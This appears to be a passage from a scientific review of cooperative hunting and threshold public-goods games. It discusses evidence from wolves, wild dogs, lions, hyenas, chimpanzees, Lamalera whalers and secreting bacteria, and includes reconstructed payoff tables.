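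In the best model for killing elk, each additional wolf raised the odds of success by 44 per cent up to a breakpoint of four wolves, beyond which more wolves made no significant difference. However, any breakpoint from two to six was plausible, and the model with no effect of group size scored only 0.42 points worse. The 235 encounters therefore give only weak evidence that group size affects killing, the final stage of the hunt. The evidence is stronger for attacking, based on 355 encounters, and the breakpoint there was also four wolves.

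Bison are larger and more aggressive than elk, and wolves find them about three times harder to kill. MacNulty and colleagues observed 239 encounters between wolves and bison from 1996 to 2013, 60 per cent of them in Pelican Valley, where bison are the main winter prey. Wolves' success in launching an attack levelled off at four wolves, as with elk, but their success in capturing an adult bison levelled off at 11, with a plausible range of nine to 13. The capture analysis used 106 encounters, and a model in which success did not level off fitted almost as well as the best model, scoring 0.46 points worse. Success may therefore keep rising beyond 13 wolves, but groups that large were rare, and the largest had 16.

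In the models' terms, the group sizes of four and 11 that MacNulty and colleagues call "threshold group sizes" are plateaus. The difference between elk and bison when a wolf hunts alone is more informative about thresholds. A single wolf captured an elk with probability 0.14 and a bison with probability 0.01.

The published solo rates and odds ratios are enough to roughly reconstruct both curves up to their plateaus. The reconstruction ignores differences between packs, so the curves' shapes are more reliable than their exact values.

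| Wolves taking part | Chance of killing a chosen elk | Chance of capturing a chosen bison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 19% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 33% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 33% | 10% |
| 11 | 33% | 23% |
| 14 | 33% | 23% |

When wolves hunt elk, the first wolf adds 14 percentage points to the chance of a kill, and each of the next three adds between 5 and 8. If a wolf loses a tenth of what a kill is worth to it by taking part, only the first wolf gains by hunting, so the hunt is a volunteer's dilemma. If it loses only a fiftieth, each of the first four gains, and cooperation can spread without first reaching a tipping fraction.

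When wolves hunt bison, the second wolf raises the chance of a capture by 0.4 percentage points and the eleventh raises it by 5. If a wolf that joins loses the equivalent of a fiftieth of the benefit of a capture, only the eighth to eleventh wolves gain by joining. In random groups of 11, cooperators would then become more common only if they already made up more than about 59 per cent of the population. The hunt has the structure of a stag hunt, although one wolf can occasionally capture a bison.

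These costs are invented, since nobody has measured how much a bison's kick harms a wolf on average. Part of the curve's shape also comes from the statistical method. If a model multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor for each added wolf, each wolf always raises the chance of success by more than the last while success is low. Because each model had only one breakpoint, none could have detected both a minimum number and a plateau. The 106 encounters were spread over groups of up to 16 wolves, an average of fewer than seven per group size, so the solo success rate of 0.01 is more an estimate from the fitted curve than a measured frequency.

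MacNulty and colleagues attribute the difference between elk and bison to individual effort. They argue that wolves work harder when a lone hunter has little chance, and that success on elk stops rising at four wolves because wolves in larger groups hold back. The bison paper's evidence for this is indirect, because it counted how many wolves took part but did not measure how hard each one tried. Wolves rarely killed the bison they captured, and MacNulty and colleagues think that killing a bison probably takes more wolves than capturing one.

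Capturing bison may not be the main reason wolves form large packs, because packs that hunt bison are not consistently larger than others. The Pelican Valley pack, which hunted bison, averaged 10.6 wolves, close to the plateau of 11, but packs in northern Yellowstone, which hunted mainly elk, averaged 10.0. In Canada's Wood Buffalo National Park, where wolves live mainly on bison, packs averaged only 8.6.

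### Wild dogs and the loss of large prey

African wild dogs run their prey down in packs. Scott Creel and N. M. Creel observed 905 hunts and 404 kills in Tanzania's Selous Game Reserve and published the results in 1995. Larger packs succeeded more often, killed several animals in one hunt more often, chased prey over shorter distances and caught larger prey. Each dog's net energy gain from hunting rose with pack size.

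Much of the larger packs' advantage came from their choice of prey. Packs with fewer than nine adults mostly killed impala, which averaged 32 kilograms. Packs of nine or more most often killed wildebeest, which averaged 93 kilograms and made up 47 per cent of their kills. Success against wildebeest levelled off at 12 to 14 dogs, a plateau similar to that of wolves hunting bison.

Creel and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of this work in two areas of Zambia, the Luangwa Valley and Greater Kafue, where bushmeat poaching has reduced the number of prey animals, especially large ones. They examined 346 kills by 56 packs. The average mass of the prey did not change as packs grew from one adult to 15, whereas in Selous it had tripled as packs grew from three adults to 20. Packs of all sizes killed mostly impala, puku and smaller antelope, and only about 2 per cent of the kills by packs of nine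 or more were large antelope.

To measure effort, the researchers put motion-sensor collars on 16 dogs in 13 packs for 31 days each. Dogs in larger packs moved farther and spent more energy, after accounting for prey density and the presence of lions. In Selous, by contrast, larger packs had made shorter chases.

The finding on prey size is stronger than the one on movement. Pack size had a small effect on movement, about 0.05 standard deviations for each standard deviation in pack size. The analysis used 40,000 one-minute records, but these covered at most 16 different pack sizes, one for each collared dog, so a margin of error based on 40,000 records makes the effect look more certain than it is. The collars also recorded movement day and night, so a dog's "effort" included travel unrelated to a chase.

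Creel and colleagues conclude that the loss of large prey reduces the benefit of hunting in large packs. This is plausible, but the study compares different places as well as different decades. Wildebeest were never common in the Luangwa Valley, so poaching cannot account for their absence there. The study measured the size of prey and the distance dogs moved, but not the success rate for each pack size, so larger packs may still have succeeded in a larger share of their hunts.

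The comparison suggests that the benefit curve in the models can vary within a species, depending on the available prey. A pack of 12 dogs gains from its last few members when it can chase wildebeest. If only impala and duikers are available, those members may add little food and still have to eat. The same pack's benefit curve could therefore accelerate in one place and level off in another.

### How observations can mislead

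Researchers who watch wild hunts do not choose how many animals take part, and the number often depends on things that also affect success, of which the choice of prey is probably the most important. *Factors affecting the hunting success of male and female lions*, a study of lions in South Africa's Kruger National Park, identifies seven variables with independent effects on success, including the number of adults hunting. The species of prey has the largest effect.

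Combining data on different prey can hide the benefit of hunting in larger packs. Suppose that small packs catch impala in 40 per cent of hunts and wildebeest in 10 per cent, while large packs catch impala in 50 per cent and wildebeest in 35 per cent. If small packs hunt impala nine times out of ten and large packs only two times out of ten, their overall success rates are 37 and 38 per cent. A graph of overall success against pack size would be almost flat, even though each additional dog might have improved the pack's chances with either prey.

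The opposite error is also possible, because animals may join a hunt that is going well. Hubel and colleagues mention that more dogs may run when they see a better opportunity, and the wolf studies counted only animals that took part in each stage. If wolves rush in when an elk stumbles, large hunting groups will have high success rates even if the extra wolves did not help.

The success of a hunt also depends on who joins. Smith and Holekamp (2023), in *Hunting Success in the Spotted Hyena*, report that juvenile hyenas often hunt hoofed animals in larger groups than adults do, and succeed less often. Hyenas reach adult skill only at five or six years old, so the presence of juveniles would make large groups look less successful than equally large groups of adults. In the Botswana pack, any chase with more than four dogs had to include an injured female, a heavily pregnant one, or both. Hubel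 and colleagues think this may explain why speed and chase distance stopped rising at four dogs, which a reader could easily mistake for a sign that extra dogs add no benefit.

Experiments avoid these problems by fixing the group size. In 1986, Frank Götmark and colleagues found that the success of black-headed gulls hunting small fish more than tripled as group size increased from one bird to seven. Researchers can't run the same experiment with lions hunting buffalo. For large carnivores, the best substitute is to compare groups of different sizes hunting the same kind of prey, as the wolf researchers did by restricting their analysis of captures to adult prey.

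### Minimum numbers and buffalo

The clearest signs of a minimum number of hunters come from hunts of very large prey. Creel and colleagues report that groups of fewer than five lions rarely kill buffalo, which are common prey for larger prides. The Hyena Project, which studies spotted hyenas in the Ngorongoro Crater, states that at least 20 hyenas are needed to bring down an 850-kilogram buffalo. At 45 to 80 kilograms each, 20 hyenas weigh 900 to 1,600 kilograms in total, which is more than the buffalo.

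A single hunter can often kill smaller prey. Smith and Holekamp describe a 48-kilogram male hyena that killed a wildebeest about three times his weight on his own. The kill took about 15 minutes, and the wildebeest got back on her feet twice. Zebra are harder for a lone hyena. Smith and Holekamp suggest that only groups may be able to kill them, and 20 or more hyenas sometimes join the chase, though 20 is not a minimum. A single Etosha lioness can kill an adult zebra once she has caught it, so the minimum number of hunters depends on both the predator and the prey.

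The threshold may vary even for the same predator and prey. According to the Hyena Project, buffalo have become more numerous in the crater over the past 40 years, and the hyenas have become more experienced at hunting them. If skill can make up for numbers, the figure of 20 hyenas applies only to a particular time and place. It is also a round number, given without success rates for 10, 15 or 25 hyenas, so it doesn't show how sharp the threshold is.

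Small groups may also kill few or no buffalo because they do not try. Hayward found that hyenas kill buffalo less often than the number of buffalo would predict. Across the sites where they were present, buffalo made up 11 per cent of the available prey and 6 per cent of the kills. *Group hunting behaviour of lions* reports that lions are also selective, and are more likely to take part in a group hunt for zebra or buffalo than for warthog. To tell whether killing buffalo requires a minimum number of hunters or small groups choose not to attack, researchers need records of small groups that attacked and failed.

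Lone wolves attack bison in about 15 per cent of their encounters. If their chance of a capture is 1 per cent, a researcher would have to watch 69 attacks to have an even chance of seeing one success, so field data can hardly distinguish 1 per cent from zero. For threshold games, the difference matters only if the effort of hunting is very small compared with the value of a capture. If the effort equals a fiftieth of that value, a lone hunter loses on average in either case.

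## Hunters that hold back and the division of the meat

Hunters in a threshold game should join in when their effort is likely to decide the outcome and hold back otherwise. Group success rates cannot test this because they don't show which members did the work. The lion researcher Craig Packer and his colleagues wrote in 1990 that once a lion belongs to a group, taking part in a hunt is a separate decision. In *Revisiting Packer et al. 1990*, an interview for Reflections on Papers Past, Packer says he addressed that decision in two other papers, one with Lore Ruttan and one with David Scheel.

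### Two hunters and one carcass

Packer and Ruttan's 1988 model compares four strategies. A cooperator attacks prey whether or not it has a companion. A cheater attacks if it finds the prey first, but if it arrives second, it leaves the killing to the other animal. A scavenger never hunts and waits for others to make a kill. A solitary avoids others and hunts alone.

A simplified version of the model shows how prey type affects these strategies. Suppose a carcass is worth 1, hunting reduces a hunter's payoff by 0.08, and two animals share the carcass equally, whoever killed it. An animal that avoids the other keeps the whole carcass.

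| | Hard prey | Easy prey |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a kill, one hunter | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of a kill, two hunters | 30% | 50% |
| Payoff to each if both hunt | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Payoff for resting while the other hunts | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| Payoff for hunting while the other rests | −0.055 | 0.12 |
| Payoff for hunting alone and keeping the carcass | −0.03 | 0.32 |

When prey is hard to catch, an animal gains by hunting only if its companion hunts too, so the pair is in a stag hunt. When prey is easy to catch, each animal does best to hunt if the other rests and to rest if the other hunts, which is a volunteer's dilemma. An animal that can avoid company does even better on easy prey, because it keeps the whole carcass. If two hunters share equally, hunting together beats hunting alone only when the pair succeeds more than twice as often as a single hunter.

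Packer and Ruttan reached similar conclusions for hunts of a single large animal. Cooperative hunting is stable only if lone hunters do much worse. Free riders become more common in larger groups because the kill needs only a certain number of hunters. If the prey is small enough for its captor to keep, cheaters and scavengers get nothing, and hunting alone is usually best unless the predators already have to live in groups. If hunters can catch several animals in one attack, each can make its own kill, and cooperation is stable whenever it makes hunting more efficient.

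Packer and Ruttan then compared 28 studies of group hunting. They found very few in which animals that hunted several prey together clearly did better than solitary hunters. They concluded that such animals probably hunt together because they already live together.

### Lions that refrain and wolves that hold back

Scheel and Packer recorded what each lion did in 64 communal hunts in the Serengeti for *Group hunting behaviour of lions* (1991) and sorted the behaviour into three strategies. Lions that refrained took no part, lions that conformed hunted in groups whose members all behaved alike, and lions that pursued hunted actively in groups whose members behaved differently. Refraining was more common when the prey was warthog than when it was zebra or buffalo. Scheel and Packer considered several explanations for refraining and concluded that it was cheating.

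The difference between prey species fits the table, where resting while a companion hunts is the better choice for easy prey but not for hard prey. A comparison between places shows the same pattern. Boesch (2002) notes in *Cooperative Hunting Roles Among Tai Chimpanzees* that all the females in an Etosha group hunt, whereas more Serengeti females cheat as hunts become easier. Lone lions rarely succeed in Etosha, so a lioness there has more reason to join in.

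Scheel and Packer also found that males refrained more than females. If males add as much to a hunt as females do, the chance that one more hunter decides the outcome does not explain this difference, so males must either lose more by hunting or get a larger share of meat that others have killed. Scheel and Packer recorded too few kills to link refraining to the success of hunts.

MacNulty and colleagues could make that link in Yellowstone because they recognised 94 wolves individually by their radio collars, coats and build. For each encounter with elk, they recorded whether a wolf went on from one stage of the hunt to the next, such as from chasing an elk to biting and holding it. They then estimated how the chance of going on changed with the number of wolves taking part, after accounting for each wolf's age and weight.

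Individual wolves began to put less effort into killing elk at a group size of about four, where hunting success levelled off. Each additional wolf beyond four lowered a wolf's odds of taking part in the kill by about a third. At that rate, a wolf in a group of eight had about a fifth of the odds it had in a group of four. MacNulty and colleagues attribute the plateau to free-riding because effort began to fall at the same group size at which success levelled off.

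The main alternative was interference, meaning that wolves in large groups get in one another's way. MacNulty and colleagues tested this and found that success in large groups did not depend on the wolves' skill, as estimated from their age, sex and weight, and that larger groups did not take longer to complete any stage. They also checked whether wolves were taking turns. A wolf that had joined an attack earlier in the day had about three times the odds of joining another, so wolves were not holding back because they had already done their part.

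Three further results fit the idea that a wolf weighs what its effort adds against what it costs:

- **Cost.** Effort fell fastest in the most dangerous task. Each additional wolf lowered a wolf's odds of taking part by about 12 per cent in attacking a herd, 16 per cent in singling out an elk and 34 per cent in killing it.
- **Benefit.** Breeding wolves, which had pups to feed, kept up their effort in large groups better than non-breeders did. Breeders were also older on average, but age did not explain the difference.
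- **Chance of making a difference.** In large groups, wolves with skilled companions were less likely to attack and single out prey than wolves with unskilled ones.

The third result is closest to what threshold games predict, because a wolf's effort matters less when its companions will probably succeed anyway. The trend was reversed for killing, but it was not statistically significant and was based on only 45 encounters. The evidence against interference is also weaker than it seems, because it rests partly on small samples in which MacNulty and colleagues looked for effects and found none.

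These data are also hard to use for fitting a benefit curve. In the models, the benefit depends on how many individuals contribute, but MacNulty and colleagues plotted success against the number of wolves at each stage, including wolves that then held back. Free riding may have caused the plateau at four wolves, in which case eight wolves that all tried hard might have done better than four. Or four wolves may have been enough for an elk, and the others held back because their effort would have added nothing. Both explanations would produce the same graph. To tell them apart, researchers would need hunts in which every wolf in a large group made a full effort, and free riding makes such hunts rare.

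### Meat that runs out and meat that others withhold

A wolf that holds back during a hunt is a free rider only if it still eats from the kill. Unlike the shared benefit in a threshold game, meat can run out, and the animals that have it can keep it from others.

Running out of meat matters most when the carcass is small. For example, a carcass might give each of five animals a benefit of 1, in a hunt that needs three hunters and costs each of them 0.2. If ten animals divide the same carcass, each gets 0.5, so the cost rises from 0.2 to 0.4 of the benefit. In groups of ten that need three hunters, cooperation cannot persist when the cost exceeds 0.31 of the benefit, so nobody would hunt. If the carcass is large enough for all ten to eat their fill, the meat behaves like a public good and 36 per cent of the population would hunt.

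Withholding meat from animals that did not hunt can eliminate free riding. Suppose the five animals share the same carcass, but those that held back each get half as much as a hunter. With three hunters, each hunter gets 1.25 and each of the others gets 0.625.

| Hunters among the other four | Gain from joining, equal shares | Gain from joining, half shares for non-hunters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
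| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.24 |

When non-hunters get half a hunter's share, a fourth and a fifth hunter also gain by joining, even though the hunt would succeed without them. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which hunting spreads to the whole population once more than 20 per cent hunt. Full participation is stable even with a smaller penalty, as long as non-hunters get less than about 76 per cent of a hunter's share.

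Withholding meat can also end hunting. Boesch describes the baboons of Gilgil in Kenya, which hunted regularly as long as their best hunter was the dominant male. Other males joined in and ate scraps from the ground. When the best hunter lost his position, the new dominant male stole all his catches. The best hunter stopped hunting, and soon the rest of the group did too.

### Chimpanzees that reward hunters

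Chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire hunt red colobus monkeys, which live 40 to 50 metres up in trees. The monkeys can escape onto branches too thin to hold the chimpanzees, which are four to five times heavier. In most hunts, some chimpanzees drive or chase the monkeys through the canopy while others block escape routes or climb ahead to ambush them. Boesch reports that 274 of 326 hunts at Taï involved more than one hunter, and that the hunters took different, complementary roles in 211 of those.

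At Gombe in Tanzania, the trees are only about 15 metres high, and 55 of 86 hunts were solitary. A lone hunter there succeeds in half of its attempts, usually in less than four minutes. This agrees with Packer and Ruttan's reasoning, because a pair that shared equally would have to succeed every time just for each member to get as much meat as a lone hunter.

Meat sharing also differs between Taï and Gombe. *Cooperative hunting in chimpanzees* (Boesch, Boesch and Vigilant, 2006) compared hunters with bystanders, which were present but did not hunt. At Taï, individual hunters did best in groups of three to five, and hunters in groups of three or four gained more than bystanders. Each of these comparisons used only eight pairs of values. At Gombe, bystanders generally did as well as hunters, and better when five chimpanzees hunted. Dominant males there get more of the meat, partly by stealing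 it, whereas at Taï a male's share depends mainly on what he did in the hunt.

Boesch measured this by timing how long each chimpanzee at Taï ate after a successful hunt:

| Role in the hunt | Cases | Average minutes spent eating |
|---|---|---|
| Captor | 139 | 58.6 |
| Climbed ahead of the prey to ambush it, without a capture | 87 | 46.7 |
| Waited under a tree for the prey to arrive, without a capture | 86 | 27.3 |
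| Drove or chased prey, without a capture | 181 | 24.2 |
| Bystander | 314 | 27.8 |

Boesch concludes that these sharing rules keep cheating rare, since an animal that only pretends to hunt gets little meat. He argues that neither rank nor closeness to the carcass explains the pattern. Dominant males at Taï rarely steal meat and get less than hunters do, and the group gathers around the captor before anyone eats much.

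The rules favour hunters less than this conclusion suggests. Drivers and chasers that made no capture ate for no longer than bystanders, and driving is the most common role. Joining a hunt still increases eating time on average, because any hunter may make the capture. Across all roles, hunters ate for about 38 minutes, and bystanders ate for roughly 72 per cent as long, just below the 76 per cent limit in the example. But the example's cost of 0.2 is invented, and eating time is only a rough measure of meat, so we cannot conclude that the Taï rules are just strict enough.

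Boesch and colleagues found that males of similar rank at Taï hunted together more often, but found no significant connection between how often two males hunted together and their genetic relatedness.

### Shares in a whale

The whalers of Lamalera in Indonesia divide their catch by even stricter rules. Alvard (2002), in *Carcass ownership and meat distribution by big-game cooperative hunters*, found that a whale there consists of privately owned shares. A man earns a right to a share mainly by taking part as a hunter, a craftsman or a member of the group that owns the boat. This finding contrasts with the view of some researchers that the meat of very large game is a public good that the hunter cannot keep. In their "show-off" model, men hunt large animals for the attention it brings rather than to feed their families.

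Alvard's *Kinship, Lineage, and an Evolutionary Perspective on Cooperative Hunting Groups in Indonesia* covers all 853 hunts between May and early August 1999 and reports crews of eight to 14 men. Boza and Számadó cite the minimum crew in traditional whaling as an example of a threshold. A man can fish alone but needs a crew to take a whale. Alvard and David Nolin therefore argued in 2002 that the whalers mainly face a coordination problem, as in a stag hunt. Each man does better in a boat than fishing alone if enough others turn up.

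Whether this description is right depends on whether the analysis takes the rules of ownership as given. Under those rules, an idle man gets no hunter's share and has little to gain by free riding, so the remaining difficulty is to assemble a crew. But someone has to enforce the rules, and each man would prefer that others did it, so the free-rider problem returns in enforcement. The shares for craftsmen and boat owners also mean that people can take part without rowing or throwing a harpoon.

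*Good Lamalera Whale Hunters Accrue Reproductive Benefits* (2004) reports that hunters, especially harpooners, had more children than other men of the same age, and that harpooners married earlier. This is good evidence that hunters benefit directly, but it does not show whether the benefit comes from feeding a family or from showing off, because a harpooner's reputation could also help him marry early.

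### Groups that do better with some non-hunters

Free riders may also be less harmful to their group than they seem. Boza and Számadó started from the observation that some lions habitually lag behind and their companions do not punish them. In their model, groups play a threshold game and compete with other groups for territory. The group with the higher average payoff is more likely to win, and its members replace those of the losing group.

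Suppose a group of five needs three hunters, and hunting lowers a member's payoff by 0.2. The average payoff is 0.88 with three hunters, 0.84 with four and 0.80 with five, but −0.08 with two. Groups with two non-hunters do best because they waste no effort. Within each group, a non-hunter still earns 0.2 more than a hunter. Competition between individuals therefore favours free riding, while competition between groups favours exactly three hunters.

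Boza and Számadó simulated populations of 10,000 or more individuals. When they added competition between groups, cooperation no longer collapsed suddenly at high costs, and populations kept a mix of cooperators and defectors unless the hunt needed every group member. When only groups competed, and groups consisted of neighbours, average cooperation settled exactly at the threshold.

They then let individuals also choose whether to help defend the territory, at a cost. If hunting and defending both had low costs, everyone did both. If both costs were high, nobody did either. At intermediate costs in well-mixed populations, individuals first did both some of the time and later split into two types, one that hunted and one that defended. Animals that refuse to hunt would then be doing other work for the group.

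Boza and Számadó acknowledge that there is little evidence for such a division in animals. Testing it in lions would require records of the same individuals in hunts and in territorial fights. The finding that males refrain from hunting more than females do is suggestive, since males also defend the pride against other males, but the model does not describe differences between the sexes.

Their conclusion that non-hunters help the group also depends on the assumption that the benefit is not used up. If the carcass holds five portions, three hunters and two non-hunters get one portion each, and their average payoff is 0.88. Three hunters alone would get 1.67 portions each and earn 1.47 after the cost of hunting. Two non-hunters are better for the group than two unnecessary hunters, but when meat is scarce, the group would do better with neither. Extra members may be worth feeding if they help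 to win fights, but in the model, average payoff determines which groups win.

### Rank and a game that changes

Spotted hyenas have a strict order of rank, and high-ranking animals can drive others off a carcass, so it is unclear why low-ranking hyenas join group hunts. Jarvey, Aminpour and Bohm (2022), in *The effects of social rank and payoff structure on the evolution*, studied this question with 3,600 simulated hyenas. In groups of five, each hyena repeatedly chose between hunting small prey alone and hunting large prey with others. A lone hunter had a 50 per cent chance of winning 5 points. A group hunt also had a 50 per cent chance of success if at least two hyenas took part, but only a 5 per cent chance if one did. The average reward from a successful group hunt was either 10 or 6 points per hunter.

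Jarvey and colleagues varied how evenly the hunters shared the reward. In the most unequal version, each hunter gets 64 per cent as much as the one ranked just above it. If all five hunt together and the average reward is 10, they get 20.2, 12.9, 8.3, 5.3 and 3.4 points in order of rank, and the lowest-ranking hyena would do better alone. If the average reward is 6, the third-ranking hyena gets 4.96 points, which is less than it would get alone, so only the top two gain from joining.

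With equal shares, nearly all the simulated hyenas evolved to hunt in groups, even for the smaller reward. Group hunting declined as shares became less equal, and the top-ranking animals then usually hunted in groups most often. The other four ranks hunted in groups about equally often, although their shares in a full group differ greatly. Jarvey and colleagues point out that a low-ranking animal's share depends on who else joins. If the fifth-ranking hyena joins only one superior, it gets 7.8 points when the average reward is 10, well above the 5 it could win alone.

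Offspring in this simulation also stayed close to their parents, so relatives often hunted together, and the researchers did not separate the effect of kinship from that of the payoffs. Free riding was impossible because animals that did not join the group hunt got none of the large prey. The simulation shows how unequal shares can discourage hunters even when none of them cheat.

In these models the payoffs stay the same while behaviour evolves, but hunting may also change the animals that do it. In *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (2026), Király, Varga and Garay let body size evolve too. When two predators meet at a herd, each either stalks or chases. Chasing takes twice as much energy as stalking but makes it easier for the partner to catch something. As predators get larger, the size of their prey grows much faster than their appetite, so a successful hunter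 above a certain size leaves meat that an unsuccessful partner can eat.

The payoffs at three body sizes, calculated from the functions in their example, are:

| Body size | Both stalk | Stalk while partner chases | Chase while partner stalks | Both chase | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.04 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.37 | Hawk–dove |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.66 | Harmony game |

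At the smallest of these sizes, each predator does better by stalking, whether the other stalks or chases, although both would gain if both chased. Selection favours larger bodies, and once there are leftovers, stalkers and chasers coexist. When one carcass can feed two predators, chasing spreads through the whole population, and individual and shared interests no longer conflict.

The final step depends on a coincidence in the numbers, which give large predators exactly the same payoff from stalking as from chasing when their partner chases. If chasing cost 0.21 per unit of body size instead of 0.20, stalking would give a slightly higher payoff and the population would remain mixed. Leftovers still reduce the conflict greatly, but whether they eliminate it depends on small differences in cost. Király and colleagues call their model a toy and chose the numbers for illustration.

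### Free riding or direct gain

Leftovers are a simple by-product benefit. The predator hunts to feed itself, and its partner gains because the carcass is too large for one animal. Many biologists explain group hunting the same way. Each animal hunts because its own chance of a meal makes the effort worthwhile, and any help to others is incidental, so there is no collective action problem. Boesch and colleagues mention that researchers have proposed by-product explanations for lions and cheetahs in places where group hunting did not directly benefit every hunter.

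Busse (2026), in *Do Chimpanzees Hunt Cooperatively?*, looks back on a 1978 letter about chimpanzee hunting at Gombe, where hunters often fled with their catch. Those observations challenged the idea that chimpanzee hunting depends on collective action. The African wild dogs in Botswana also fit an account of hunting that does not depend on collective action, since an individual's kill rate did not improve when companions were running too.

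Animals that hunt only for their own gain should hunt more readily when prey is easy to catch, whereas free riders should hold back more, because a companion will probably make the kill. Serengeti lions refrained more when hunting warthog, which are easy prey, as free riding predicts. The responses of Yellowstone wolves to skilled companions also suggest free riding, since a wolf concerned only with its own chance of a kill would have no reason to try less when others are good at hunting.

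Both explanations can apply to the same hunt. In a volunteer's dilemma, the hunter gains enough from its own effort to make hunting worthwhile, and those that rest are free riding. Taï chimpanzees fit neither explanation completely, because hunters gain directly but only if others play their parts, and the sharing rules reduce what bystanders get.

Studies of carnivores lack data on how much each animal eats. MacNulty and colleagues inferred that wolves that held back had stayed close to feed, but did not measure their share of the carcass. Boesch wrote in 2002 that researchers had yet to measure meat intake directly for individual social carnivores. Without such measurements, researchers can show that a wolf made less effort in a large group, but not how much it gained by doing so.

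## Goods secreted by bacteria, yeast and tumour cells

Unlike a dominant hyena, which can drive others off a carcass, a cell has little control over an enzyme it has released, and any nearby cell can absorb the food that the enzyme breaks down. Neighbouring cells also benefit when a cell secretes siderophores, which are small molecules that bind scarce iron so that cells can take it up, or growth factors, which are proteins that stimulate cells to divide.

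West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, describe the standard test for such a public good. Researchers grow two strains that differ only in whether they make the molecule, first apart and then together. If the molecule is a public good, the producers grow faster than the non-producers when the strains are apart but slower when they share a culture. Experiments on siderophores, protein-digesting enzymes and enzymes that destroy antibiotics have mostly found this pattern.

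The test shows that cells share a benefit, but it gives little information about the shape of the benefit curve. In a shaken flask, all the cells are exposed to the same concentration of the molecule, so non-producers grow faster than producers by the amount that production slows growth, whether the benefit rises in a straight line, levels off or jumps. To find the shape, researchers have to vary the number of producers or the concentration of the good.

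### From contributors to concentrations

A cell responds only to the concentration of a secreted good around it, so the threshold is a density of producers rather than a fixed number, as it may be for lionesses in a hunt. Suppose that cells can grow only if a digested nutrient reaches 10 units, and that each producer in a nanolitre of liquid (a millionth of a millilitre) raises the concentration by 2 units. The threshold is then five producers per nanolitre. If there are 10 cells per nanolitre, half of them must be producers. If there are 20, a quarter is enough, and if there are only four, even a population of only producers fails. In *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*, Károlyi and Scheuring likewise point out that the benefit of enzymes depends on the density of producers as well as on their share.

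The group size n in the models is therefore the number of cells within the volume over which the molecule spreads, and k is the number of producers needed in that volume. Both are hard to measure because the volume depends on how fast the molecule diffuses, how long it lasts and how quickly cells absorb it.

Dilution raises the number of producers needed but does not by itself bend the benefit curve, because the concentrations from separate cells add up. The curve bends because of how cells respond to the concentration. Growth levels off once a cell's uptake systems are working at full speed. At low concentrations, a cell may not get the minimum energy it needs to stay alive, and a toxin may kill prey only above a certain dose. A curve with both a threshold and a plateau is S-shaped.

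Large groups create a further problem for the threshold explanation. In a shaken flask, a secreted molecule spreads through the whole culture, so all the cells form one group. If a million cells need half a million producers, the chance that one cell's production decides whether the group reaches the threshold is at most about 0.0008, even if researchers grow many such flasks and mix their contents between rounds. Production can then persist only if it lowers a cell's fitness by less than 0.08 per cent of what the good adds. In large well-mixed cultures, whether producers persist therefore depends mostly on how much of the good they keep for themselves.

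### A soil bacterium that grows better in company

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that feeds on dead matter and other microbes. It moves in swarms and secretes enzymes and antibiotics, and microbiologists often compare its feeding to that of a wolf pack. Much of the case for that comparison comes from *Cell density-dependent growth of Myxococcus xanthus on casein* (Rosenberg, Keller and Dworkin, 1977), which reports an experiment on two strains grown in liquid with casein, a milk protein that cells cannot absorb until enzymes have cut it up.

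Neither strain grew measurably at low densities. Above about 10,000 cells per millilitre, both grew faster as their numbers increased. Between that density and 10 million cells per millilitre, one strain's doubling time fell from 15.2 to 8 hours, and the other's fell from 26 to 8.5 hours. Enzyme activity in the liquid was proportional to the number of cells. When Rosenberg and colleagues supplied casein that was already digested, the bacteria grew normally at low density and their growth did not depend on the number of cells, so they needed a dense population only to digest the casein.

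This looks like a threshold, since a sparse population fails and a dense one thrives. But a smooth curve could produce the same observations. Marshall and Whitworth (2019), in *Is "Wolf-Pack" Predation by Antimicrobial Bacteria Cooperative?*, report that growth in the 1977 experiment followed a hyperbola as the concentration of digested casein increased. A hyperbola rises steeply at first and then levels off, with no flat stretch at the start. If the concentration of digested casein is proportional to cell density, the published doubling times are enough to sketch the whole curve:

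| Cells per millilitre | Doubling time, first strain | Doubling time, second strain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 hours | 184 hours |
| 10,000 | 15.2 hours (measured) | 26 hours (measured) |
| 100,000 | 8.7 hours | 10.3 hours |
| 1 million | 8.1 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 10 million | 8 hours (measured) | 8.5 hours (measured) |

A population that doubles once in 80 hours is hard to tell from one that does not grow. A real minimum density could also arise without any step in the benefit. In the sketch, if 1 per cent of the cells died every hour, the first strain would shrink at densities below about 1,200 cells per millilitre and grow at higher densities.

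Needing a minimum density to survive would not make digestion a threshold game, because producers would still need no minimum share of the population to spread. Deaths that strike producers and non-producers equally do not change which type grows faster. That would still depend on the hyperbolic benefit curve, which levels off and so has no tipping fraction. All the cells in Rosenberg and colleagues' cultures produced the enzyme, so they could not observe the game itself. They measured how growth depends on the density of producers, but not how much production slows a cell's growth or how a non-producer would fare among producers.

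Other microbes also grow better in groups when their food needs digesting. *Nutrient complexity triggers transitions between solitary and colonial growth in bacterial populations* compared *Caulobacter crescentus* cells in tiny chambers on xylan, a large plant carbohydrate, and on xylose, the simple sugar that makes up xylan. Growth rates on xylan rose with the number of cells and reached a plateau at 40 to 110 cells, while crowding reduced growth on xylose. *Selection for increased quorum-sensing cooperation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* notes that this bacterium's growth on casein also depends on its starting density. These results show a plateau or a benefit from density, but they don't establish that growth requires a minimum number of cells.

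### Can one *Myxococcus* cell hunt alone?

Casein in a shaken flask is a poor model of prey on a surface, because *Myxococcus* cannot swim and its secretions do not mix evenly through soil. More than forty years after the casein study, Marshall and Whitworth wrote that it was still the only evidence that the bacteria feed more efficiently together. They also found no evidence that predation requires a minimum population.

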